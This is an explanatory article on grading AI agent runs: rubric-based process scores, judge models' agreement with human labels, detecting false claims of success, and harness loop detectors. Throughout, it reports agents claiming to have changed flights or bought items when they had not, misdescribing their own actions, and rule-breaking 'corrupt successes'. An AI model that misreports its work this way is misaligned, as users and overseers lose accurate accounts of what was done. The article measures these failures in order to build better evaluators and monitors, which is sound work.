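$$\text{process score}=\frac{\sum_{i\in A} e_i}{\sum_{i\in A} m_i}$$

Here $A$ is the set of criteria that apply to the run, $e_i$ is the number of points the agent earned on criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is the maximum available. In one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, the user asks what a window seat costs on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for establishing whether direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price, for a score of 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the last criterion would have been left out of both sums and the agent would have scored 9/9 for the same search.

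The outcome is a separate yes or no, and it can differ sharply from the process score when a website blocks the agent. Suppose an agent has to move a customer's return flight to 27 May on the airline's public website, and the criteria are to find the page for changing bookings (2 points), identify a suitable flight (3 points) and make the change (5 points). The agent finds the page and the flight, but the site requires a password that the customer never supplied, so the agent stops and explains the problem. Under the verifier's rules, a login requirement is outside the agent's control, so the agent also gets full credit for the last criterion and its process score is 10/10. The outcome is still a failure because the customer's flight hasn't been changed.

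If the agent had hit the same login wall and claimed that the flight was changed, it would have lost the last five points for a false claim, and its process score would have been 0.5. If it had found a legitimate way around the wall and changed the flight, it would have passed on both measures. The verifier treats sold-out products and CAPTCHAs (tests to keep bots out) like login walls, but it deducts points for giving up after a single failed attempt.

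The process score helps a team decide what to fix. A run that scores 1.0 but fails on outcome suggests a problem with the test set-up or the website, while a score of 0.5 suggests a problem with the agent. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, the verifier passed 63.5% of a GPT-5-based agent's runs on process and 39.9% on outcome. Blocked websites may not explain all of this difference, because a run needs only 0.8 to pass on process and can do so even if it loses points for the final answer. Human graders also agreed with one another less about process than about outcome, since they had to decide what the agent could reasonably have done.

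### Faults in the criteria

A judge can read a run correctly and still return the wrong verdict if its criteria are bad. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of their verifier's gain in agreement with people to better criteria, though they call this estimate anecdotal. They also identify several recurring faults in criteria written by language models.

Models often add requirements that aren't in the task. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, then find songs by the performers on Spotify. An early version of the verifier also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without the three added criteria, the same work scored 5 out of 6, or 0.83, and passed.

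Another fault is penalising one early mistake repeatedly. An agent had to find which member of NSYNC and Backstreet Boys has the longest surname, then report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake, but the right answer was Kirkpatrick. If the second criterion requires Kirkpatrick's net worth, the agent loses points twice for one error in counting letters. The Universal Verifier instead checks whether each later step was reasonable given the agent's earlier conclusions, so the agent kept its points for looking up Timberlake's net worth. The separate outcome verdict can record that the user still got the wrong answer.

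The remaining problem comes from writing the criteria after seeing the run. When one model call both wrote and scored the criteria, the model tended to write lenient ones that the agent had already met. Rosset and colleagues fixed this by having the verifier write the criteria before it sees the transcript.

In *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the judge inspects the application or the recording before it writes any criteria. Sun, Yu and colleagues argue that an instruction such as "save a note" doesn't identify where the app keeps its notes, so a judge that skips this inspection may look in the wrong place or assume files that don't exist. To keep the agent's run from influencing the criteria, they require the instruction itself to justify every mandatory criterion. The judge can look for evidence in the folder where the app stores notes, but it can't fail the agent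 for saving the note elsewhere. This rule matters most when the judge has only a recording, because it then sees the agent's steps before it writes the criteria. The Universal Verifier also adjusts its criteria to actual conditions, but only after it has written them from the task.

### Judges that inspect the environment

The WebVoyager judge, WebJudge and the Universal Verifier all score a recording of the run. A screenshot can show an edited document without showing whether the agent saved it, and a judge can't find out by reading the recording more carefully. Some newer judges are agents themselves and can check the state of the environment directly.

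Cui and colleagues' judge starts with the evidence that is easiest to examine, the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, and stops there if the answer is clear. Otherwise it looks at earlier screenshots. If the answer is still unclear, it runs commands or operates the application itself. For example, it can open a shop's order page to verify that an agent has bought a book. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and intentions, which in weak agents are full of mistakes that could mislead the judge. Checking a task is usually easier than doing it. On OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, the judge needed 17 steps on average, while an agent built on the same model needed 28.5 to attempt the task.

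Sun and colleagues also grade the evidence by its source. A file read or a screenshot taken after an action is evidence of what happened. The judge can use the agent's announcement that it has finished to decide where to look, but can't accept it alone as proof that a requirement was met. The judge described in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) must similarly link each criterion to its evidence and state how uncertain it is.

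A judge with access to the environment can also damage the evidence, for instance by opening an application that rewrites its settings. Sun and colleagues restrict their judge to a fixed list of read-only commands. The harness has to keep the environment running, or save a copy of it, until the judge finishes, which takes more storage and time than saving a transcript.

### Should a grader look at the path?

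Anthropic warns against checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls because this can reject correct runs. He et al. (2024) gave the same reason for not grading web agents against a stored "golden" path. Other designers give the agent's route some weight. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), for example, prompts its judge to consider the route as well as the outcome.

On Mohammadi's support desk, a sequence check that required the tools in a set order caught all 50 faults of the type it was written for and raised no false alarms on the scripted agent's correct runs. When a language model drove the agent, the same check flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other automatic checks had passed. Some of those may have been real faults, because the other checks had no rule for that type. Others may have been false alarms, because a model varies its steps in ways that a scripted agent never does.

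Grading only the outcome has the opposite weakness, because it passes runs that broke the rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for such a run. A refund issued without the eligibility check would be an example. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a milder problem in coding agents, the "Lucky Pass", in which a poor process still ends in a correct patch. Lucky Passes made up 0.5% to 23.2% of successful runs, depending on the model.

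Lucky Passes seem a weaker reason to fail a run than corrupt successes. If the patch is correct, the user has what they asked for, and an untidy process mostly raises doubts about whether the agent would succeed again. But a refund that breaks policy is wrong even if it never happens again. It makes sense to score the quality of the process separately, and to fail a run that reached the right result only if it broke a stated rule.

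This also removes much of the apparent conflict with Anthropic, whose sample refund task requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and limits the refund to $100. A grader can require the eligibility check to come before the refund and leave the agent free to do everything else in any order. It is harder to decide which steps are real requirements and which are merely the designer's habits.

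### "Unknown" verdicts, separate judges and votes

A judge that must answer yes or no will guess when the evidence is missing. Anthropic advises giving it another option, such as an instruction to return "Unknown". Sun and colleagues' judge marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. A run passes if all mandatory requirements are met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise, the judge abstains when it has access to the live environment. It reached a decision on 82% of runs on AndroidWorld (a benchmark of phone tasks), 78% on OSWorld and 70% on ScienceBoard (scientific software). On OSWorld, 89% of its decisions matched the benchmark's own grader, compared with 80% of all runs when abstentions counted as failures.

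When a judge abstains, the run has no verdict, and the reported success rate depends on how the harness counts such runs. Suppose a judge passes 40 of 100 runs, fails 38 and abstains on 22. The success rate is 40% if abstentions count as failures and 51% if the harness leaves them out. Leaving them out also biases the score towards tasks that are easy to verify. Having people grade the abstentions avoids both problems, but 22 runs in every 100 is a lot to read.

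Anthropic also suggests a separate judge for each dimension of a task, so that a friendly tone doesn't raise the mark for accuracy. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* does this with a prompt to consider one criterion and ignore the rest. The number of calls grows with the number of criteria, and the judge may have to read the same long transcript in each call. As a compromise, the Universal Verifier rates each screenshot against all criteria in one call. For 47 screenshots and three criteria, this takes 47 calls instead of 141.

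Voting means running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. It helps only if the judge makes different mistakes each time. Mohammadi took three votes from the step-checking judge, which raised the time per run from about 10 seconds to 30 with no measurable gain. The majority missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases all three votes were wrong. Cui and colleagues did see an improvement from repeated checks, probably because their judge can take a different route through the evidence each time. Sun and colleagues found that adding a check with visual evidence helped more than repeating the same kind of check.

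The Universal Verifier can repeat just its last three scoring stages, taking the median process score and the majority outcome. Three votes add only six calls to the original 65. With identical prompts, the verifier's agreement with people varied between 0.64 and 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Rosset and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the model writing different criteria each time. Voting can't average that out, because all the votes share one set of criteria.

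## How often do judge models agree with people about agent runs?

In recent tests, the better judge models agree with people on roughly 80% to 90% of agent runs, about as often as two people agree with each other. But this percentage is a poor measure of a judge's quality, because when an agent rarely fails, a judge that marks half of the failed runs as successes can still reach 90% agreement.

### Why raw agreement misleads

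Suppose people label 100 runs of a weak agent and find 10 successes and 90 failures. A judge that fails every run without reading it agrees with them on 90 runs. A judge that reads the runs and passes 5 of the successes and 5 of the failures also agrees on 90, so raw agreement can't distinguish the two judges.

**Cohen's kappa** can. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance if the judge and the people each handed out their usual share of passes at random:

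$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The judge that reads the runs passes 10% of them, the same share as the people. By chance, both would pass a run 1% of the time and both would fail it 81% of the time, so the expected chance agreement, $p_e$, is 0.82 and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. For the judge that fails everything, $p_e$ is 0.90 and kappa is 0, while perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1. If the agent had succeeded in half of the runs, 90% agreement with five wrong passes and five wrong fails would have given a kappa of 0.8.

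The same thing happens when nearly every run succeeds. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, uses one of its judges to check whether the simulated user behaved properly. A human grader passed 90 of 100 runs on this criterion. The judge agreed with the grader on 77% of the runs, but its kappa was only 0.14. A judge that passed every run would have agreed on 90%.

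Kappa counts false acceptances and false rejections equally, so two judges with the same kappa can make opposite mistakes. A team therefore also needs to know the rate of each type of error.

### AgentRewardBench: no judge above 70% precision

The usual starting point for judges of web agents is *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,302 runs from agents built on four models. The 351 tasks came from five benchmarks, including WebArena. Six researchers who work on web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and recorded whether each run succeeded. A second person labelled one agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 for agreement between the experts.

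Lù and colleagues then compared 12 judges with these labels. No judge had a precision above 70%, so the experts had labelled at least 30% of the runs each one passed as failures. The best judge, GPT-4o reading a text outline of the final web page along with the agent's steps, had a precision of 69.8% and passed 83.1% of the runs the experts had labelled successful. The weakest had a precision of 52.5%.

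The experts labelled 946 of the 1,302 runs as failures, and such a high failure rate lowers a judge's precision. Given that mix, GPT-4o's figures imply that it passed roughly 13% of the failed runs. A judge with the same error rates would have a precision of about 86% on an agent that succeeds half the time.

Many of the mistakes came from judges trusting the agent's own account. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. Another user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased them.

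The human labels contain errors too. Rosset and colleagues, who built the Universal Verifier, had an expert recheck 30 runs that the benchmark's annotators had labelled successful, and the expert disputed eight. In one of those, the task was to open the listing whose image was a desktop screenshot, and the agent had opened one with a phone screenshot. A judge that correctly failed any of the disputed runs would have been scored as wrong. With only 30 runs, the true share of disputed labels could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%, and some of the disputes may reflect a stricter definition of success. The recheck covered only labelled successes, so it couldn't find successful runs that had been labelled as failures.

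### The Universal Verifier on CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues tested their verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a new collection of labelled runs. All the runs came from Fara-7B, a small computer-use model from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench. Two annotators from Browserbase, an outside company, labelled each of 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites.

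The table gives the results for outcome verdicts, with each older judge on its usual model.

| | WebVoyager judge (GPT-4o) | WebJudge (o4-mini) | Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **WebTailBench:** false acceptance | 45% | 22% | 1% |
| False rejection | 24% | 33% | 32% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| **Online-Mind2Web:** false acceptance | 60% | 40% | 8% |
| False rejection | 12% | 12% | 31% |
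| Kappa | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The verifier almost never passed a failed run, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. A success rate measured with it would probably be too low.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Online-Mind2Web figures in the table use labels that the Browserbase annotators could change after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. On the labels they gave before seeing the verdict, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, against 0.57 between the two people, and it rejected 62% of the runs that people had called successes.

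The second set may well be more accurate. Of the 34 outcome judgments that changed, 31 went from success to failure, and one annotator described errors they had missed. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly but chose a car when a cheaper one was still visible in the results. The annotator had at first trusted the run because the method looked sound. However, people who have just read a judge's arguments are no longer an independent check on that judge. After seeing the verdicts, the two annotators agreed with each other slightly more often (82.5% instead of 79.6%), yet their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53 because more runs now counted as failures, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

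The WebTailBench figures have a different weakness. The designer developed the verifier on the same 140 runs, so some of the final agreement may be specific to them. Over 32 experiments in three weeks, kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7. The largest gains came from general rules. For example, the verifier was failing runs over trivial points, such as an unsupported remark that most Coursera courses can be audited for free, so the designer told it to separate nitpicks from critical failures. A coding agent that started with blank prompts and the same design principles reached about 0.55 in roughly a day, mostly by tightening the wording for individual cases.

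### Better design or a better model?

The judges in the table also run on different models, which accounts for most of the gap in false acceptance on WebTailBench. When Rosset and colleagues moved the older judges to GPT-5.2, false acceptance fell from 45% to 10% for the WebVoyager judge and from 22% to 7% for WebJudge. But both also rejected many more of the successful runs, 44% for the WebVoyager judge and 57% for WebJudge. Their kappas stayed well below the verifier's, which is why its designers credit its design for the better agreement.

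Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested six judging methods on each of five models, and no elaborate method was significantly more accurate than the simplest one on any model. The simplest method shows the model the task, the actions and 48 evenly spaced screenshots. The test used 931 runs of phone agents that people had labeled, 53% of them successes, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. WebJudge scored 3.1 points lower than the simplest method and used 20 times as many tokens. With the two weakest methods excluded, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of method 11%.

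Both results can be right. The phone study didn't include the Universal Verifier, and its simple judge already had a carefully balanced prompt. The verifier's extra steps are also meant to catch false details in an agent's final answer, and these may matter more in web research than in phone tasks that end in a visible change of settings. Until someone runs both judges on the same data, it seems sensible to try a strong model with a simple prompt first, and to add stages only if they reduce errors on labelled runs.

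The models also made mostly opposite errors. Wang and colleagues examined runs that at least four of five existing judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5 mini, there were 48 such runs, and 30 were successes that the judges had rejected, often because the evidence appeared midway through the run and the judges relied on the last screenshot. With an older Qwen model, 71 of 78 were failures that the judges had passed, typically because they missed a condition such as "nearest" or accepted a half-finished task.

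### Why some reported kappas are much higher

Several 2026 benchmarks report better agreement for their own judges. *iOSWorld* (2026), which tests phone agents, reports a kappa of 0.77 on task success. *EVIDENT* (2026) grades both whether the task succeeded and whether the agent's claims rest on evidence. It tested three judges on 126 runs and found kappas between 0.82 and 0.87, and the judges disagreed with people mostly about the evidence. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports the highest figure, 0.94, based on 960 runs across 16 applications that three annotators rescored without seeing the judge's scores.

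Some of these judges are probably good, and some tasks are easier to judge than others. It is easy to check whether an app contains a new calendar entry, but two people can reasonably disagree about whether an agent has "compared" two products. Reported agreement also depends on how a study counts ambiguous cases. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92, but it counted annotators as agreeing with the judge whenever they found a case ambiguous, which can only raise the figures.

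Small changes to a judge can also greatly reduce its agreement with people. When *iOSWorld*'s judge scored steps separately instead of reading the whole run, its kappa dropped to between 0.51 and 0.61, mainly because it became more lenient. It wrongly accepted 188 individual criteria, compared with 79 for the judge that read the whole run.

### False success

A **false success** is a run in which the agent says it has finished but the environment shows that it hasn't, as when an airline agent reports a flight change it never made. Such failures are especially harmful because the customer believes the problem is solved, so nobody follows up before she gets to the airport.

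*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers 9,876 runs by eight models from the public τ²-bench leaderboard, of which 1,730 failed. A program sorted the failures by their closing messages, counting phrases such as "has been processed" as claims of success and "unable to" as admissions of failure. By this count, the agent claimed success in 36% of the failures and admitted failure in 44%, and the rest were unclear. A manual check of 200 failures agreed with the program on 91.5%. False claims of success ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to write reasoning for why an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had. τ²-bench's own grader may have rejected some runs in which the claim of success was true.

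Advani then gave five judge models 295 runs, about a third false successes, a third real successes and a third honest failures. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. No judge got above 0.64 with any of five prompts, which included a checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn. Giving the judges the task's full specification, with the list of expected actions, didn't help. These scores are poor, but the judges were older models such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini.

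Simple text classifiers did better. One trained on labelled runs, using only the frequencies of words and word pairs, reached an AUROC of 0.85 on tasks outside its training data. However, it depends heavily on the vocabulary of that data. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to around 0.8.

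Advani's claim that such detectors find four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge is harder to accept. When each method flagged 10% of runs for human review, the detector caught 72% of the false successes and the judge caught 13%. But the reported precisions imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs used to test the detector and about 45% of those used to test the judge. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of them.

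A second experiment, on the app-based benchmark AppWorld, has a similar problem. The detector scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54 at telling false successes from honest failures. Both kinds of run had failed, so a judge that correctly failed every run would have scored about 0.5.

### Does the agent's closing message mislead the judge?

Confident closing messages seem to explain little of the judges' weakness on τ²-bench, although Advani attributes it to them. Deleting the closing message changed the five judges' AUROC by only −0.02 to +0.08, and the judges still mostly couldn't separate false successes from real ones. The judges did treat runs that ended with a claim of success as more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure. That comparison is a less direct test, because an admission is usually true and a good judge should take it into account.

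Li tested the effect of the message with a randomised experiment on coding agents. The material was 2,100 patches, from 21 agents working on the same 100 SWE-bench Verified issues. Each judge scored every patch three times, in random order:

- with the issue and the patch alone
- with the agent's own final message added
- with a final message that the same agent had written about a different issue, as a placebo

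The agent's own closing message had no detectable effect on how often any of the three judges accepted patches that fail the tests. On about 820 such patches, acceptance changed by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. The 95% intervals rule out average increases of more than about 3.5 points. The placebo had no detectable effect either.

These judges made many mistakes even without a message. In Li's main experiment, they saw only the issue and the patch, so persuasive wording can't explain their errors. Their median false acceptance rate across 35 agents was 66% for Gemini and GPT-5 mini and 40% for GPT-6 Sol, though some of those patches may be correct fixes that the tests reject.

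The two studies differ in ways that could explain why they reached different conclusions. Li's judges could examine the patch, while a judge of a customer service run has to work out what happened from a long conversation that the agent partly wrote. The judges in the coding study were also mostly newer. The message probably carried little information in that study, since an agent that submits a patch will usually describe it as a fix, whether or not it works.

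A closing message may affect the judge more when it replaces an admission of failure. Advani took failed runs in which the agent had admitted failing, and had a model rewrite the final message as a confident claim of success, changing nothing else. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs. So a false claim can sway a judge, even if showing closing messages does no harm on average. Neither study tested the effect of the agent's reasoning during the run, where several of the errors on AgentRewardBench began. A team can easily check its own judge by scoring the same runs with and without the agent's commentary.

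### What to measure before trusting a judge

Published error rates don't transfer well to a new product. Li gave the same 1,240 τ-bench conversations to several judges with the same prompt. GPT-5 mini passed 57% of the failed conversations and rejected 19% of the successful ones. GPT-6 Sol passed 7% of the failed conversations and rejected 79% of the successful ones, in part because it enforced a policy rule that the benchmark's database check ignores. A team that knew only one of a model's two error rates would badly misjudge either model.

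The team therefore has to label some of its own runs and calculate both rates, each with an interval. Suppose people label 50 runs as failures and the judge passes five of them. The estimated false acceptance rate, $\hat p$, is 10%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works reasonably well for small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

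where $n$ is 50 and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The numerator comes to 0.138 ± 0.092 and the denominator to 1.077, which gives an interval from 4% to 21%. The judge might pass one failure in 25 or one in five. Even if it had passed none of the 50, the upper limit would be 7%. With 200 labelled failures and the same 10% rate, the interval would narrow to between 7% and 15%. The false rejection rate needs the same calculation on runs that people labelled as successes.

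If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, people would have to label about 250 randomly chosen runs to find 50 failures. An alternative is to sample by the judge's verdict, as *CUA-Universe* did with 480 accepted and 480 rejected runs, but the results then need reweighting. Of the 480 rejected runs, 25 (5.2%) were full successes. *CUA-Universe* calls this share of wrong rejections the false-negative rate, but it differs from the false rejection rate, which is the share of successes that the judge rejected. With these counts, the false rejection rate is about 5% if the judge accepts half of all runs and about 17% if it accepts only 20%.

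The formula also assumes that the labelled runs are independent. Fifty failures from ten tasks contain less information than fifty from fifty tasks, because a judge that misreads one attempt at a task will often misread the next. Labellers should not see the judge's verdicts, and two of them should label some of the same runs so the team knows how much agreement to expect. The measured rates apply only to that judge, prompt and agent, and a new version of the agent can change them even if the judge stays the same.

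## How does a harness detect that an agent is stuck in a loop?

A harness can detect simple loops without a judge model by comparing each of the agent's steps with earlier ones. Some agent harnesses do this during the run and can warn or stop the agent. An evaluation harness can also check saved transcripts afterwards to count the runs that contained a loop. The pass rate doesn't show how many runs looped, because an agent that repeats one call until it hits the step limit scores zero, the same as an agent that tries ten different approaches and fails.

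### Two definitions of a loop

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop by exact repetition. A step is a repeat if the agent made the same tool call earlier in the run and got the same result. In one of the paper's runs, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for the next unvisited server and got the coordinates 3,0. It then made the same search twice more without marking that server as visited, so the result couldn't change and both of those searches were repeats.

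Let $a_t$ be the tool call at step $t$ and $o_t$ its result. A function $\kappa$ normalises the call, so that differences in spacing or in the order of the arguments don't count. Each step then has a signature $x_t=(\kappa(a_t),\,o_t)$, and

$$s_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_t=x_i \text{ for some earlier step } i<t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An action counts as a repeat only if its result matches the earlier one byte for byte, so rereading a file after editing it isn't a repeat if the agent sees the new text. A run with at least one repeat is a looping run, and the **loop rate** is the share of runs that loop.

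*TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing how agents behave over a run, follows the state of the environment instead. A cycle is a stretch of the run that leaves a state and comes back to it, without visiting any other state twice on the way. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of one step. A cycle counts as a loop only if it is identical to the cycle immediately before it, with the same actions and the same states. The first pass doesn't count because the agent may use what it learned to try something else. The **loop ratio** is the share of all steps that fall in these repeated cycles:

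$$\text{loop ratio}=\frac{\sum_{l_{ij}\in\mathcal{L}_{\text{loop}}}(j-i)}{\text{total actions}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loop}}$ is the set of repeated cycles. The cycle $l_{ij}$ starts in the state after step $i$ and ends in the state after step $j$, so its length is $j-i$.

### The same run under both definitions

Suppose an agent has to move a customer's return flight on an airline's website. It starts on the booking page, and the "Change flight" button doesn't work.

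| Step | Action | Page afterwards | Exact repeat? | In a *TIDE* loop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Open fare rules | Fare rules | No | No |
| 2 | Go back | Booking | No | No |
| 3 | Search 27 May | Flight list | No | No |
| 4 | Go back | Booking | Yes | No |
| 5 | Open fare rules | Fare rules | Yes | No |
| 6 | Go back | Booking | Yes | No |
| 7 | Click "Change flight" | Booking | No | No |
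| 8 | Click "Change flight" | Booking | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Click "Change flight" | Booking | Yes | Yes |

The exact-repeat rule flags five of the nine steps. *TIDE* counts two, which gives a loop ratio of 22%. Both definitions catch the dead button, but only the exact-repeat rule flags steps 4 to 6. In steps 5 and 6 the agent rereads rules it has already seen, but it searched for flights between the two readings, so the identical cycles aren't back to back. Step 4 is a dubious repeat, since the agent was returning from a page it had just seen for the first time. If the run had ended after step 6, the exact-repeat rule would have flagged it as looping, but its loop ratio would have been zero.

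When the state is the page the agent sees, *TIDE*'s definition is stricter than the exact-repeat rule. Every step in a repeated cycle has the same action and result as a step in the previous cycle, so the exact-repeat rule flags it too. The two definitions can also give different results when a tool's reply doesn't show the state. For example, an agent adding two suitcases to a booking might call `add_bag` twice and get "OK" both times. The exact-repeat rule would flag the second call, even though the agent is doing what the customer asked. A harness that compared the database before and after that call would detect the change.

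Published figures depend heavily on which definition researchers use. *TIDE* found a loop ratio of at most 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of five environments, including puzzles, simulated household chores and a simulated shop. Chen and colleagues found a loop rate of 21% for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into tasks for an agent with tools. The loop ratio measures the share of steps spent in loops, whereas a single repeat anywhere in a run is enough to raise the loop rate. The tasks were also different, so the newer model probably isn't worse.

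### Detectors in running systems

A detector that can interrupt the agent needs more evidence than a single repeat. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has a detector that is on by default and can stop a run automatically. It checks only events since the user's last message. *Tool-loop detection* describes a detector that is slower to intervene, in OpenClaw, another open-source agent system. It keeps a history of the last 30 tool calls and by default responds in stages.

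| Pattern | OpenHands | OpenClaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same call, same result | 4 times | Warning at 10, block at 20 |
| Same call, repeated error | 3 times | Same limits |
| Two calls that alternate | 6 cycles | Same limits |
| Messages from the agent with no progress | 3 in a row | No check listed |
| Calls to an unavailable tool | No check listed | Block after 10 |
| History too long for the model | Repeated errors | Separate guard |

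OpenClaw also has a circuit breaker that triggers at 30 calls without progress, regardless of their pattern. A separate check covers polling, in which an agent repeatedly asks whether something has finished. As of May 2026, all of these were off by default. OpenClaw recommends turning them on for smaller models and says that the strongest models rarely need them.

The separate guard is on by default. When the history grows too long for the model, OpenClaw compresses it and lets the agent continue. The guard then watches the next three tool calls and stops the run if all three have the same tool, arguments and result. A low limit makes sense here because compression can delete the agent's record of what it has just done. A detector that keeps its own log can catch repeats that the agent has no way to notice. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of losing this record on Qwen3-8B, a small open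 model, at 300 points shortly after compression. The model repeated its most recent call 3% of the time when the record of that call was still in its context, and 49% of the time when they removed it.

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, also uses a language model to check periodically whether the agent is stuck. This check raised false alarms, and pull request 20701 in the project's repository is meant to reduce them by giving the model the user's original task. For example, if a user asks for a licence notice at the top of 40 files, the agent has to make 40 nearly identical edits, and a model given only the edits could easily mistake them for a loop.

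Gemini CLI has a simpler check for exact repeats, according to koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, a source file from another project that copied the approach. Consecutive identical calls trigger a message telling the agent to step back, and a second detection stops the run. Comments in the file also say that two other coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, have no loop detection and trust the model. This account is second-hand and may be out of date.

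Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate of 21% is consistent with OpenClaw's advice about strong models, because these models may loop fairly often by the researchers' count and still rarely set off a runtime detector. Even Qwen3-8B's looping runs averaged only 6.5 repeats with a compressed history, and those could be repeats of several different calls. Many such runs would never reach OpenClaw's first warning at ten repeats.

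A basic detector takes only a few lines:

```
counts = {}        # empty it whenever the user sends a message

after each tool call:
    call   = tool name and arguments, in a standard order and spacing
    result = output, without times, durations or process numbers
    limit  = 20 if the tool is used for polling, otherwise 4

    counts[call, result] += 1
    if counts[call, result] >= limit:
        report a loop
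```

This detector doesn't trigger on the airline run because "Go back" and "Change flight" have each produced the same result only three times. One more click on the dead button would correctly trigger it. But one more "Go back" to the booking page would also trigger it, even if the agent had looked at a different flight each time. Counting only consecutive repeats, as OpenHands does for its first pattern, avoids that false alarm but misses an agent that cycles endlessly through three pages.

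OpenClaw might warn about the three-page cycle but probably wouldn't block it. If its detector counts matching calls anywhere in its 30-call history, each of the three calls can appear at most ten times, which is enough to trigger a warning but not a block.

### False alarms

Polling is the clearest case of useful repetition. An agent waiting for a long software build may check the build's status every minute and get "in progress" each time. The exact-repeat rule flags the second check. With a limit of 20, the agent could wait about 20 minutes before the harness blocks it, which is too short for some builds. OpenClaw also counts repeats separately for each run, so a scheduled agent that makes the same calls each time doesn't carry over its count from earlier runs.

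Repeated test runs can also look like a loop. A coding agent runs the tests, edits the program and runs the tests again. If the same tests fail with the same message, the second run is an exact repeat, but the agent has learned that its edit didn't work. A harness could avoid this false alarm by resetting its count of repeats whenever the agent changes a file, but it would then miss an agent that kept making useless edits.

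A detector that compares calls but not their results would raise many more false alarms. When Qwen3-8B ran on CodeGym with a compressed history, about 30% of its repeated calls returned something new. After Chen and colleagues trained the model to avoid loops, that share rose to 70%, because the model had stopped making most of the useless repeats. A larger share of the detector's alarms would therefore be false with a better agent.

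Some detectors check the model's text, since a model can also get stuck repeating a word or phrase. *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a request to explain internet addresses in binary. IPv6 addresses, the newer kind, often contain long runs of zeros. Cursor mistook the zeros for a loop and cut the answer off. In another thread, *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, a reply to a user says that loop detection can trigger wrongly during long tasks with many changes. These reports show that false alarms happen in commercial products, but not how often. The documentation for OpenHands and OpenClaw gives thresholds but no measured error rates, so a team using either would have to label some of its own runs to estimate them, as it would for a judge model.

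### Missed loops

Exact matching misses a repeated call if the agent changes a single character. If a search for "flights LAX 27 May" finds nothing and the agent tries "flights, LAX, 27 May", the two calls have different signatures, even if both return an empty list. Counting similar calls as repeats would catch this, but most similar calls seem to be useful.

Chen and colleagues measured near-duplicates, which are calls to the same tool with different arguments that either return the same result or differ only by a small edit. With an uncompressed history, these made up 47% of Qwen3-8B's actions on CodeGym, and they were more common in tasks the model solved than in tasks it failed. An agent that explores a grid has to make many similar calls, so a detector that flagged them all would keep interrupting it.

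Timestamps cause the opposite problem by making equal results look different. If a status command prints the current time, its output is different on every run, and an agent can run it forever without an exact repeat. OpenClaw therefore ignores details such as a command's duration, process number and working directory. OpenHands ignores the timestamps it adds to events but compares the content of each result, so a time printed in the output would presumably still hide the repetition.

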